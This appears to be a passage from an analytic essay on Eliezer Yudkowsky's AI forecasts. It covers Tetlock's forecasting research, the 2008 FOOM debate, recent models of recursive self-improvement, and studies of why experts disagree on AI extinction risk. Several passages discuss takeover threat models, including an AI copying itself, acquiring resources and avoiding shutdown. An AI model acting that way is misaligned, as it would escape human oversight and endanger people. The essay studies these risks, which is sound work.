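The scoring rule that Tetlock used penalises overconfidence. It takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose that events of some type happen 75 per cent of the time. A fox who always says 75 per cent has an average penalty of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. A hedgehog who always says 95 per cent has an average penalty of 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275. Both are on the right side of even odds equally often, but the hedgehog scores worse because she is overconfident.

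Yudkowsky has some of the hedgehog's habits. He complained to Ngo that many people had never used a deep generalisation that covers new cases, and he contrasted his own generalisation with the habit of blaming capitalism for everything. Tetlock's hedgehogs would probably have contrasted their big ideas with other people's in the same way. This suggests that an outsider with no other evidence should expect someone who reasons this way to be overconfident. Yudkowsky could still be right, since some big ideas are correct.

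Later tournaments support Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo more directly. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting competition with about 500 questions on world affairs. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the best 2 per cent into teams of "superforecasters". Most remained unusually accurate in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead. They typically started from how often similar events had happened, then adjusted their estimates in small steps.

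So people can forecast well without a tested theory. But we know how good superforecasters are from the scores on many predictions they made in advance. Their judgment passed the kind of test Ngo wanted for Yudkowsky's theory. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky has a comparable record of scored forecasts about AI.

The tournaments may also be weak evidence about advanced AI. Most of the questions had answers within a year, and Tetlock found that his earlier experts' accuracy fell close to chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Forecasters can learn from many past elections and border clashes, but nobody has yet built a machine much more capable than people. Forecasters who start from past frequencies also tend to predict that nothing dramatic will happen, which scores well in most years but very badly in the most important ones.

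### The 2008 forecast about self-improvement

An earlier forecast of Yudkowsky's is a closer test, because it was also a conclusion about AI drawn from a general argument. In 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive, in *I Heart Cyc* and other posts. Hanson expected a gradual change, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Yudkowsky thought it likely that an AI would at some point improve so fast that it far surpassed everything else, over weeks or hours instead of years, which he called "FOOM".

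Yudkowsky's argument started from the difference between spending and reinvesting. A bondholder who spends her £10 of interest each year keeps receiving £10, but if she buys more bonds with it, her income grows exponentially. He argued that natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that human brains, while hardly changing themselves, had then improved technology at an exponential rate or faster. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would add a feedback loop that neither process had. Yudkowsky thought such a system should "either flatline or blow up", because its progress would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

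Yudkowsky drew this evidence from natural selection and human beings, which he later told Ngo were the only major data on general optimisation. Hanson doubted that these two cases could support as much as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky had argued that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could go well past the human level by correcting them. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

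A commenter also asked how Yudkowsky could call a gradual course unlikely when he had written, in *Hard takeoff* (2008), that no mathematics could predict the course of such an event in numbers. Yudkowsky replied that predicting where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but a small gap makes a hit unlikely only if the possible paths are widely spread, and he had little evidence about their spread.

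Deep learning then produced rapid progress by another route. In a follow-up discussion with Bensinger and Tallinn, Yudkowsky wrote that AI in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for in 2008. In the conversation with Ngo, he described his mistake as making a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He said he had focused on the most interesting way for AI to advance quickly and had missed the boring one, using far more chips.

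Ngo thought this distinction was mainly semantic. Kelvin's case suggests that it is useful, because a physicist who knows that Kelvin's formula is correct for a solid ball can keep the formula and correct the description of the Earth. But anyone who had relied on his date for the Earth would still have been badly wrong.

Yudkowsky also said he had always meant that self-improvement would take AI much further once it had got far enough, not that it would bring AI to human-level generality. His 2008 posts mostly support this. He compared a new AI to a baby that would flatline almost at once if it had to improve itself, so programmers would have to push it along first. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. But he also wrote that an AI would probably be able to sustain its own improvement "considerably before" it slightly surpassed people. In that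 case, self-improvement would also account for some of the progress towards human level.

The posts also made claims about the earlier stage that have held up poorly. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. But language models have improved greatly with fairly simple designs, enormous quantities of text and more computing power. He was right, though, to emphasise learning over storing facts, and to dismiss Cyc, a project that stored knowledge as hand-written statements and that Hanson had defended.

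He wrongly expected slower progress than people made with ordinary methods. Ngo is right that real-world complications tend to make an abstraction less relevant, but that doesn't necessarily mean the outcome will arrive more slowly or be safer.

### The feedback loop in late 2026

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction.

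Claude is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, full autonomy would mean identifying a problem, deciding what to do, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use without a person. Anthropic based its measurements on Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Claude's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with other tasks could raise that figure, and time spent waiting for experiments could lower it.

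Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their basic model, the answer depends on three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another:

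total feedback = *s* + *a* × *b*.

In the sum *s* + *ab*, *s* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of further improvements, *a* is the effect of better algorithms on what AI can do, and *b* is the effect of more capable AI on the discovery of improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum is above 1. Suppose *s* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6. The sum is then 0.7, so progress would gradually slow if nobody added people or chips. If *b* rose above 1.2, progress would accelerate by itself.

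Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate the real threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable AI models are. To meet it, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on the gains reported for AI engineers, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, and 15 per cent to about 4 times. They stress how uncertain both figures are and say that the effect has recently been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

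Their model also shows why "flatline or blow up" was too stark. If the total is 0.5, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. If it is 1.5, each takes about 29 per cent less time. In the first case progress slows, but efficiency could double several times before anyone would call it flat, and developers can offset the slowdown by adding chips and researchers. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected programmers to improve an AI without any benefit from recursion until it could improve itself. Instead there has been an intermediate stage in which AI helps a good deal and people still direct the work. A commenter on *Hard takeoff* had suggested something similar, that self-improvement would start more gradually if people improved an AI's skills one at a time.

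Ngo's criticism therefore holds for the period up to now. The abstraction gave Yudkowsky a poor picture of how AI would become capable, and he underestimated how likely a long stage of partial feedback was. His claim about what happens after that stage has not been refuted, and it looks more relevant than in 2021 because the feedback loop it describes has begun to matter.

Yudkowsky's takeoff argument has not been tested, because nobody has observed an AI that can do all of AI research. It will also be hard to test in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction, a comparison Yudkowsky made in 2008. In this model, rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Yudkowsky also said his argument would still hold if the takeoff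 lasted two years, and the early part of such a takeoff might look like ordinary fast progress.

Some of his other forecasts are easier to check. In 2021 he told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, though two months later he reduced this to a very tentative guess. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities. He also said he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and those are now on sale.

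In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky put the probability that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at above 16 per cent, and Paul Christiano put it below 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's judgment by at least two to one. Neither forecast came from expected utility theory, so the result is evidence about his judgment of AI progress and not about his theory of agency.

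### What divides the experts

If advance predictions could settle the dispute, the two sides should be able to name some that would change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 22 people in two groups to look for such predictions, and it published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

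The two groups spent weeks discussing the question and looking for other questions, answerable before 2030, that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

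Moving a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to 1. No single evaluation is likely to provide that, especially if the sceptic thinks that people will notice dangerous abilities and respond to them. This partly supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that no feasible advance prediction would satisfy his critics. But the concerned group did not expect near-term results to change its view much either, so its confidence also depended on beliefs that such results would hardly test.

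The organisers chose these small groups for their disagreement, and people may be poor judges of how they would react to future evidence. The groups made their forecasts before AI agents could do much research or attack an outside company. Their longer-term forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might happen and how people would respond before then.

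Another possibility is that many sceptics have never considered the argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts split broadly into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, although 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

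An expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence has not examined and rejected it, so her lack of concern is weak evidence against the strong claim. But the survey doesn't show that learning about the idea makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching a random half of a group of experts the best arguments for and against the thesis, then asking the whole group how likely they think a catastrophe is.
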